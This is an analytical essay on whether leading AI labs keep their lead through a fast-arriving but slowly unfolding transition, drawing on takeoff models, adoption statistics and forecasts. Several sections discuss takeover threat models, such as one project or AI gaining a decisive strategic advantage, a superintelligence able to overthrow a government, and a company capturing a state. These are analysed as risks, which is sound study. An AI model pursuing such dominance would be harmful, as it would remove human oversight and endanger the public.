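# Do compute and talent advantages last if transformative AI arrives soon but takes years to unfold?

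## The question: early arrival, slow unfolding, and what it means to stay ahead

A frontier lab is a developer whose best artificial intelligence (AI) models are at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Google, the maker of Gemini. A lab trains such a model by using many thousands of specialised chips to adjust a very large program until it does well on text, code and practice tasks. It then needs more chips to run the finished model for customers. Compute is the computing capacity that a lab can use for research, training and serving customers. Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

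Transformative AI is AI that can change the economy and science at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people instead use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems generally smarter than humans. A timeline is the time from now until a stated AI capability exists, and people in the industry mostly give short ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave about even odds in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, meaning models that match Nobel Prize winners in intellect. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in late 2025 that he would be very surprised if no model could do things people cannot by 2030, Fortune reported. The forecasters at AI Futures use another milestone, the point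 at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using its AI coders. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasts concern different capabilities, so their dates are not directly comparable.

What happens after such a date is a separate question. Takeoff is the period from AI that can do much human work to AI far beyond it. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into actual use across companies, public bodies and physical industry. Amodei's example of slow diffusion is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which young start-ups adopt many months before a large food seller does, because the larger company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. But slow adoption explains only part of the gap between a model's test scores and its effect on the economy. Models also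 fall short on real work, which faster adoption would not fix. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's own routine tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

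The transition consists of takeoff and diffusion. Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could come a year or two after the "geniuses", or at a stretch five. Would the labs that start the transition with the most compute, the best researchers and the strongest market position still be ahead when it ends?

### Timelines and takeoff

Since a timeline can be short or long and a takeoff fast or slow, there are four combinations.

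| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Today's labs build AI that can do much human work within a few years, and AI far beyond it follows within months. | Today's labs build AI that can do much human work within a few years, but the rest takes years more. |
| Long timeline | Decades of modest progress end in a sudden jump, perhaps at a company that does not yet exist. | Progress is gradual both before and after AI can do much human work. |

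A "slow" unfolding is slow only relative to faster forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring the pace by how many years of progress, at the rate human scientists used to manage, fields like batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. On the fast view, AI then improves AI inside data centres for some months, with little visible outside, and afterwards technology that would have taken people centuries arrives in months or even days. On the slow view, the same feedback needs automated factories as well as software, because chips and the machines that make them are physical, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster than before.

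Cotra thinks differing views on how long takeoff will last lie behind much of the dispute about AI risk, since people who agree on short timelines can expect very different things to follow. Those with the very shortest timelines often use a less demanding definition of AGI, which makes takeoff look longer because it is measured from an earlier point.

The two axes of the table are also not independent, and people disagree about the direction of the link. Altman has argued that early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. Cotra guesses that if takeoff is slow, the first milestone probably comes later too. A commenter on the forum post discussed below argued the reverse, that a slow takeoff brings the milestone sooner because useful but limited AI tools exist well before it and speed up the research that leads to it.

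### The case for short timelines and slow takeoff

Altman brought the combination of early arrival and slow unfolding to prominence in February 2023, when he called it "the safest quadrant" in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay considered four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed. Altman wrote that a slow takeoff gives people time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe, and society time to adapt. Short timelines would help because coordination among developers looked easier early on and because less unused compute would have accumulated. He still expected a transition that started slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

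The essay gives this reasoning in a sentence or two. Two forum writers with no ties to OpenAI's leadership developed it some months later in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though they said neither of them fully believed it. They grant that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be safer still, if anyone could choose it. But they argue that the sooner AI arrives, the more likely it is to unfold slowly.

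Part of the support for this comes from the state of the industry in 2023. The few frontier labs were all Western, and most took the dangers seriously, so an agreement to slow down at a critical moment seemed more feasible than it might be ten years later among a larger, more mixed group. Training also took so much compute that nobody could do it unnoticed.

The rest of the support comes from the idea of a compute overhang, a stock of compute much larger than AI developers are using. If a government banned large training runs while chip factories carried on as before, the first lab to resume after the ban could go straight to a far larger run instead of scaling up gradually, and capability might jump too. For example, at Emberson's growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a lab with an unchanged share of the world's compute would have about eleven times as much after a two-year ban (3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 10.9).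 Using compute as it becomes available brings powerful AI sooner but leaves less spare compute for a sudden jump. The example assumes, however, that chipmakers would keep expanding while the ban held back their biggest customers, which seems doubtful. A commenter on the post made the related point that chip manufacture depends on a fragile supply chain, which a few participants could slow down for everyone. If production slowed, a pause would leave a much smaller overhang. A lab that pays for more chip production also adds to the supply that makes an overhang possible.

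A month during takeoff may be worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and regulators can respond to something that exists. Another commenter guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later, during takeoff. If so, pausing makes sense only when a month of takeoff is worth less than two months of waiting. A third commenter thought it was worth ten for alignment research (the work of making AI do what people intend). Both figures are off the cuff, but they show what someone would have to estimate to settle the matter.

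The bluntest objection in the comments was that a company cannot choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. The post's reply largely agreed, but said that labs have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff. This concession damages the post's argument, because a lab might hurry, get the short timeline, and still face a fast takeoff.

The coordination argument's second weak point is that it depends on leads lasting. The cautious labs of 2023 must still be in front when the dangerous moment comes. The two writers say that short timelines make this more likely, but they also expect a slow takeoff to involve more actors and to spread powerful models more widely. If the takeoff lasts for years, newcomers have time to join, and the number of labs that need to coordinate may no longer be small.

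At an event in February 2026, Altman said that takeoff would be faster "than I originally thought" and that OpenAI's AI was already speeding up the company's research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. That same month, Amodei still described a "soft takeoff" along smooth but steep curves.

### Whether time favours the leader

If the effects of transformative AI all arrive at once, whoever is ahead that month wins. In Cotra's extreme case, a country whose six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology could probably impose its will on everyone else. Being able to catch up within a year would not help its rivals.

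A transition of several years weakens that reasoning, because followers can use the time to buy chips, hire researchers and learn from what the leader has released. But the leader can use the same years to build its next models with the help of its better current ones and to spend its larger revenue on more compute, so a small lead can grow. Patel and Amodei argued over this. Patel observed that the top labs keep "shifting around the podium every few months", which is odd if having the best coding model helps a lab build the next one. Amodei answered that the help had been too slight to matter until recently but was now snowballing. Their positions are compatible about the past but differ sharply about the future. A long transition favours the leader if its advantage compounds faster than others can copy it, and otherwise favours the followers.

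### What counts as a decisive advantage

People who say a lab has a decisive lead may mean different things. Often they mean only that it has the best model, which can change with a rival's next release.

They may instead mean that the lab will keep the largest share of the industry's profits, though not necessarily as a monopoly. Amodei expects AI to resemble cloud computing, where entry takes so much capital and skill that only three or four companies compete, and they earn margins that are moderate but well above zero.

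In its strongest sense, staying ahead means being able to dominate rivals or states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Altman had something close to this in mind in 2023 when he warned of the harm an autocratic regime with a "decisive superintelligence lead" could do.

Having the best model, earning the most profit and being able to dominate are different kinds of lead, and having one usually doesn't imply having another. A lab with the best model can earn little from it if a nearly equal model sells for much less. A lab with the second-best model can earn the most if its customers find switching inconvenient. Even a very profitable lab is still subject to the state that taxes and regulates it. A lab might also gain the means to dominate from a model it never sold, and its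 revenue and public rankings would then give little warning. Profits build up over the whole transition, whereas a lead that allows domination might need to last only long enough for someone to use it.

### Who leads in December 2026

Three assets might keep a lab ahead through the transition: compute, talent, and market position. Talent means the researchers and engineers who choose what to try and make large training runs work. Market position means customers, revenue, and the easier access to capital that comes with them. The assets are linked, since revenue pays for both chips and salaries, but a lab can gain one while losing another.

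No lab leads on everything. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) reports that the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are level at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Released models therefore show no sign yet of an early lead that compounds. The order also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first across fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but call it bad at software engineering. Anthropic is ahead in revenue, at an annual rate of $81 billion, while OpenAI is heading towards roughly $70 billion. This lead is recent, as Anthropic entered 2026 with $9 billion of the two labs' combined $30 billion, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic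 has also committed to more compute. Its purchase and lease commitments come to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half of the spending due after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates that actual spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Talent is harder to count, and none of Parekh's measures covers it. Parekh's "two-horse race" also leaves out Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs a large cloud business. Kan and colleagues judge Google's new Gemini 4 Neon much improved but overrated.

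## How long the transition may take, and what sets its length

For the transition to happen, AI has to become able to do the work, companies and public bodies have to put it to use, and factories, laboratories and building sites have to turn new designs into physical things. These three processes overlap but run at different speeds. Each faces different obstacles, so it is consistent to forecast that one will be fast and another slow.

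### Capability

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts as readily automatable if organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and reorganisation and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do so. Davidson says the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to workers, so AI at the 20% point could add about $10 trillion a year.

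Davidson assumes that an AI's capability depends on the effective compute that went into training it, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm halves the compute a lab needs for the same result, effective compute has doubled. Takeoff time is then a distance divided by a speed:

takeoff time ≈ gap in effective compute ÷ yearly growth in effective compute

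Both quantities are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a gap of four means 10,000 times as much effective compute.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, split the speed into three parts. Over the previous decade, rising spending had added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to the largest training runs, cheaper compute had added 0.1 and better algorithms had added 0.4, for a total of 1, or tenfold growth a year. Davidson guessed that these figures would be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 during the crossing, for a total of 1.3. Spending would grow more slowly because labs would reach the limits of their budgets or of the world's supply of AI chips. Algorithms would improve about twice as fast because AI would do part of the research.

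| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (per year) | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5, or about 3,000 times | 1.3 | 2.7 years, which Davidson rounds to 3 |
| Aggressive | 1, or 10 times | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Conservative | 8, or 100 million times | 0.5 | 16 years |

The evidence about the gap is much weaker than the evidence about the speed. Brain size has a large effect on intelligence in people and animals, which suggests that a modest increase in compute might be enough to close the gap. The tasks in a job also depend on one another, so an AI that can cleanly take over a fifth of a job may be close to doing all of it. But the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI suits some of them far better than others, so AI might be able to do the easiest fifth long before the rest. Later evidence supports this last argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in *Responding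 to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems but can't take over from his video editor.

The final report for Open Philanthropy reaches the same three-year median in more steps. It starts from a gap of four orders of magnitude. If AI gave no help with research, crossing that gap would take 8 years by a simple calculation, or 12 with a more careful treatment of human investment. Once AI automates part of the work on algorithms and chips, the figure drops to 5. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. The median run took 2.9 years, and 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5. The slides' aggressive and conservative cases fall just outside that range but inside Davidson's own range of about four months to 20 years, which makes some allowance for sudden jumps and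 deployment delays, both of which the model leaves out.

AI's help with research shortens the estimate from 12 years to 5. The size of this effect depends on how much the tasks AI can't do hold up the ones it can. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model represents these bottlenecks with a single parameter, ρ, in a standard formula from growth economics. Davidson set ρ to −0.5 after looking at similar cases elsewhere in the economy. For example, if AI does a share *s* of equally important research tasks in unlimited quantity while people continue the others at their old pace, this value lets research speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*)². The limit is about 1.6 times when AI does a fifth of the tasks, 4 times at half and 100 times at nine-tenths. Because most of the acceleration comes near the end, a takeoff can finish abruptly even without a sudden breakthrough.

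The model also implies that early arrival makes a slow takeoff less likely, though still possible, whereas Altman argues that it makes one more likely. If AI that can do everything needs little compute, the compute gap between it and less capable AI can't be large. The biggest training run will also still be using a small share of the world's chips, so a lab can scale up quickly by taking a larger share.

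Some of Davidson's guesses have already failed. Davidson expected investors to wake up to AI around 2034 and put the median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks at 2043. Investors woke up about a decade early. The current growth in compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI comes to about 0.6 and 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, against the 0.3 that Davidson allowed for the crossing. (The comparison is rough, because those figures cover all compute and Davidson's covers only the largest training run.)

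Revenue is a poor guide to whether Davidson's three-year period has started. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $150 billion a year, a tiny fraction of $10 trillion, but Davidson's starting point depends on what AI could do if organisations adapted to it, and most haven't. Davidson also made a separate estimate for AI and chip research alone, with a best guess of five years for the share of tasks AI could do to rise from 20% to 100%. Anthropic has reported that by August 2026 its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If that counted as passing the 20% mark, the five years would end in 2031. It may not count, because leading a piece of work is different from being able to replace the people on it, and the figure leaves out chip design. But a rise from under 1% to more than 26% in six months is also much faster than the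 five-year estimate would suggest.

Davidson's speeds assume that labs can keep adding compute at a good rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if they can't. Their measure of capability is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute as well. Steady growth in compute therefore drives both, and the result is a simple proportion:

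growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach that milestone falls in the years of slower growth.

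Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Two families is a small sample, and they do not treat the result as decisive.

A weaker point in their theory is its assumption that compute alone limits research on algorithms, so that adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. METR has since spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, it concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that heavy use of AI in research probably explains most of the increase. Research labour evidently matters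 now, but METR's finding doesn't settle whether it could keep making up for slower compute growth over several years. If it can't, and spending does slow in 2028, the slowdown would come in the middle of the transition on Amodei's dates and give followers several more years to catch up.

### Use in the economy

Davidson's model ends when AI is able to do the work. In the February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei told Patel that there are two steep exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. His evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Even the "country of geniuses" would not sell infinitely fast, so he allows up to five years for revenue to reach the trillions. With AI at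 that level, revenue might grow three- to tenfold a year from a base of hundreds of billions.

Patel replied that "diffusion is cope", meaning that slow adoption is a comforting excuse for what the models cannot do. Companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages worldwide, even though hiring is slow and risky. He argued that AI should be easier to take on, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes, every copy can share what the others know, and a manager who has vetted one copy has vetted them all. If companies still prefer people, AI must lack something, most likely the ability to learn on the job. A human video editor learns a client's taste over six months, whereas a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job on the first day and not improve.

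Amodei conceded part of this, saying that today's models are not "basically at AGI" and that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed. But Amodei said large organisations would still be slow to adopt even a very good tool, as they have been with Claude Code. Amodei also thought that models might not need to learn on the job as humans do, because they can take in days' worth of reading at once, and that labs had a good chance of solving on-the-job learning within a year or two anyway.

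A leading lab's prospects depend heavily on what is limiting the use of AI. If organisations are the obstacle, use will grow steadily and rivals will have time to match each product. But if AI still lacks a necessary ability, the first lab to supply it could win many customers in a few months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton-based critics of AI hype, expect a slower transition than either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world and still count as "normal" in their sense. They use the label to reject the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Their thesis does not depend on progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who accepted it because GPT-5 disappointed them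 may have misunderstood it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the central claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. On this view, a better model would speed up the transition only a little.

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown even faster than Amodei expected. It grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, a pace of about fourteenfold a year, without the slowdown he half expected. For illustration, if Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew tenfold a year from $150 billion, it would pass $2 trillion in a little over a year. At threefold a year, it would take a little under two and a half years.

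The number of businesses using AI has risen far more slowly. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and by late 2025 about 10% did. The Bureau then widened its question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, so the older and newer figures aren't directly comparable. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at between 17% and 20% from December to May. With the same wording, the share had reached 24.6% by early October, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. AI use is much more common at large companies. Willison (2026),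 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the share rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October among firms with at least 250 employees. The next figures will be harder to interpret, because an executive order has since led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead.

Businesses have also become good at predicting their own adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, reported that just over 20% in late 2025 expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21% were. New models came out throughout those months, but adoption did not jump in response. This counts against the idea that each advance in capability quickly brings a wave of new users. It doesn't rule out a wave once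 models can learn on the job, since no lab has yet sold one that learns as an employee does.

Even the businesses that use AI mostly use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census survey's 2026 supplement, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, probably in part because the Census sample includes so many tiny businesses. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In the Census data that Tabarrok cites, 95.7% of businesses reported no effect on employment,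 and those that did report one were split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer.

Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold while the share of American businesses using AI grew by about 40%. Some of the difference comes from customers abroad and individual subscribers, but much of it must come from customers who already used AI and now use far more of it. Diffusion can therefore be fast in Amodei's sense while being slow in Narayanan and Kapoor's. This also means a leading lab's income may depend on a fairly small group of heavy users, whom a rival could try to win over.

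National productivity, or output per hour worked, shows little effect from AI so far. It rose an unremarkable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures are volatile, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the official release gave no reasons for the rise. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

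None of this distinguishes Patel's explanation from Narayanan and Kapoor's, because weak models and slow organisations both lead to light use and small gains. Epoch's trials of AI on its own work are better evidence, because Epoch was eager to automate and its staff know AI well. The models still fell short, which suggests that their limited ability is a large part of the problem, at least for the present generation.

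### Physical technology

An AI that could do all of science would still have to get things built. Astral Codex Ten imagines a traveller taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if every Roman were eager to help, the traveller would have to create a coal industry, then oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchips, before starting on the aircraft. Optimists answer that a clever enough AI would design robots to build the factories, but sceptics reply that someone would first have to build the robots.

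The fast and slow takeoffs that Ajeya Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence differ in what sets the length of the transition. In the fast takeoff, AI gets far enough ahead in software to find ways around the physical steps. In the slow one, it has no such shortcut and must first automate its own supply chain.

The two views also differ in what people outside the labs would notice beforehand. On the slow view, physical technology speeds up before AI can do all of a scientist's work, because factories are part of the feedback loop. On the fast view, it barely speeds up before then. US manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is a crude proxy for progress in robotics or batteries, but it shows no sign that Cotra's slow takeoff has begun. Growth this low is what someone would expect before a fast takeoff, or if no takeoff were coming.

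Some delays have little to do with engineering. Amodei pointed out that curing a disease requires discovering a drug, manufacturing it and getting it past regulators. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach the public even in an emergency, and polio still exists after half a century of vaccination. An AI lab controls few of these steps. The longer this part of the transition lasts, the more of the gains will probably go to whoever owns the factories, trial sites and licences, unless the lab buys into those businesses or designs machines that make the existing ones worthless.

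### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Patel has come to expect faster AI progress, but still considers present models weak. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of the reason was progress in mathematics, where models went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because a researcher can try many ideas and see from a score which ones work. Models that are still bad at most jobs could therefore be good at producing better models. Patel imagines them making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. They would then also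 work on how models can learn on the job.

Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arriving within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, by contrast, describes a compounding revolution that is less than five years old and could take a century. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he observes that AI has given most people hardly any new physical goods and still barely affects their daily lives. Both forecasts could in principle come true, since Christiano's is about what an AI could do and Lambert's is about ordinary life.

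In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan doubts that even this would put everyone out of work at once, because no milestone inside a lab does that by itself. But the condition means that, of the main views, the one expecting economic use to spread most slowly depends partly on what happens in the capability stage.

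Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued about that stage in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself many times over on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this happening within about three years above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20% and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Today's leading labs would need to stay ahead for a year or two on Kokotajlo's dates and for about fourteen years on Erdil's, which is longer than OpenAI has existed.

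## How a lead changes when research speeds up

A lab that is six months ahead today could be much further ahead, or hardly ahead at all, once AI does a large share of the research. Which is true depends partly on how the lead is measured. A calendar lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A capability lead is how much more the leader's AI can do at a given moment. When research speeds up, the capability lead can grow while the calendar lead shrinks.

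### Head start and length of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that one project's chance of dominating depends on how its lead compares with the length of takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level. In past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's chapter summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A project with that lead finishes a takeoff lasting days before its nearest rival begins, but if takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

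A transition of several years falls between these cases. Bostrom thought the leader might still gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", because of what he called the crossover, the point after which an AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than the outside world does. Each improvement then helps the AI make further improvements, so a rival that enters takeoff just behind the leader can be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. Before the crossover, Grace points out, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that other projects are improving about as fast.

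Paul Christiano wrote a dissent for the same summary, arguing that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. The group will usually sell or lease that technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world, and he thought such a large jump was unlikely.

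The labs have since closed much of that gap by growing. For example, a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to produce as much as Christiano's team would after its 10,000-fold gain. Anthropic's annual revenue is already close to $100 billion. But a company this large cannot take anyone by surprise. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize other people's.

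### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo later argued that one project could come to dominate even in the gradual takeoff that Christiano expected. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of a single project or AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

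Kokotajlo argued from military history that a thirty-year lead was enough for domination in the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress goes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be worth as much, or about four months if it goes 100 times faster. Leads of that size are common in technology. Kokotajlo also argued that the leader could keep or even extend its lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

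Commenters criticized the historical analogy. The thirty-year figure comes from great powers, which already made up a large part of the world, whereas an AI company starts far smaller. The United States had roughly a thirty-year advantage in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan, and it still failed politically. The essay also miscalculates when it equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. Six months at 10 to 100 times the speed is only 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of thirty.

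Kokotajlo withdrew the final step in early 2021 for a different reason, which he gave in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in private ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has ten ideas its rival lacks. If the field finds ten ideas a year, the rival needs a year to catch up. If the field finds a hundred a year, the rival needs only about five weeks, so the leader's lead in time is nine-tenths shorter even though it is still ten ideas ahead.

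Whether this happens depends on how much the projects share. Suppose first that every project hoards everything and that its speed depends only on the ideas it already has. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each project doubles its stock every year. The follower is one year behind. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800, so the gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. It goes through exactly what the leader went through, a year later. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the three seconds do not change. (If the leader also had more chips, it would be a faster car, and its calendar lead would grow as well.)

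Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. In the analogy, most of the acceleration comes from a wind behind both cars. Say the leader starts ten ideas ahead in a field that produces ten a year, and research then speeds up tenfold. Over the next year both projects pick up 90 public ideas, while the leader finds 10 more in private and the follower finds 8. The lead grows from 10 ideas to 12. But the follower is now gaining 98 ideas a year, so it would reach the leader's current total in about six weeks.

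If most progress is public, faster research doesn't give the leader the benefit that Kokotajlo had expected. Research that goes ten times faster reduces the lead needed for domination from thirty years to three, but it also cuts a three-year lead to about four months. The leader has about a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the speed-up.

Kokotajlo's review kept two steps of the original argument: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that such leads are common. It also described a way around the problem. If a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, Kokotajlo thought that would probably be enough, because others would have access to much less of its progress. He gave no calculation for the 30%. He and Christiano also disagreed less than they had thought. Christiano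 accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that he imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it.

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The question matters because a war this month would be fought with the weapons each side has now, however soon one side could match the other's. Similarly, a quick takeover depends on the capability lead, while the calendar lead measures how long the opportunity will last.

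### If copying takes a fixed time

Some of what a leader knows becomes public at once, but rivals have to work out the rest from its products, its former staff or their own experiments. Call the time between a leader's advance and a follower's reproduction of it the copying lag. If the lag never changes, the capability lead follows from a simple product:

capability lead = leader's pace × copying lag

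Suppose followers always copy the leader's advances after six months. If research becomes ten times as fast, they are still six months behind, but that gap now contains five years of progress at the old rate. Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead is thirty years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, so a six-month lag would become decisive once progress was 60 times that fast.

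Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. If a follower took just as long to copy the leader as before, a gap of 4 points would have grown to nearly 8, even if the leader did nothing new to protect its work.

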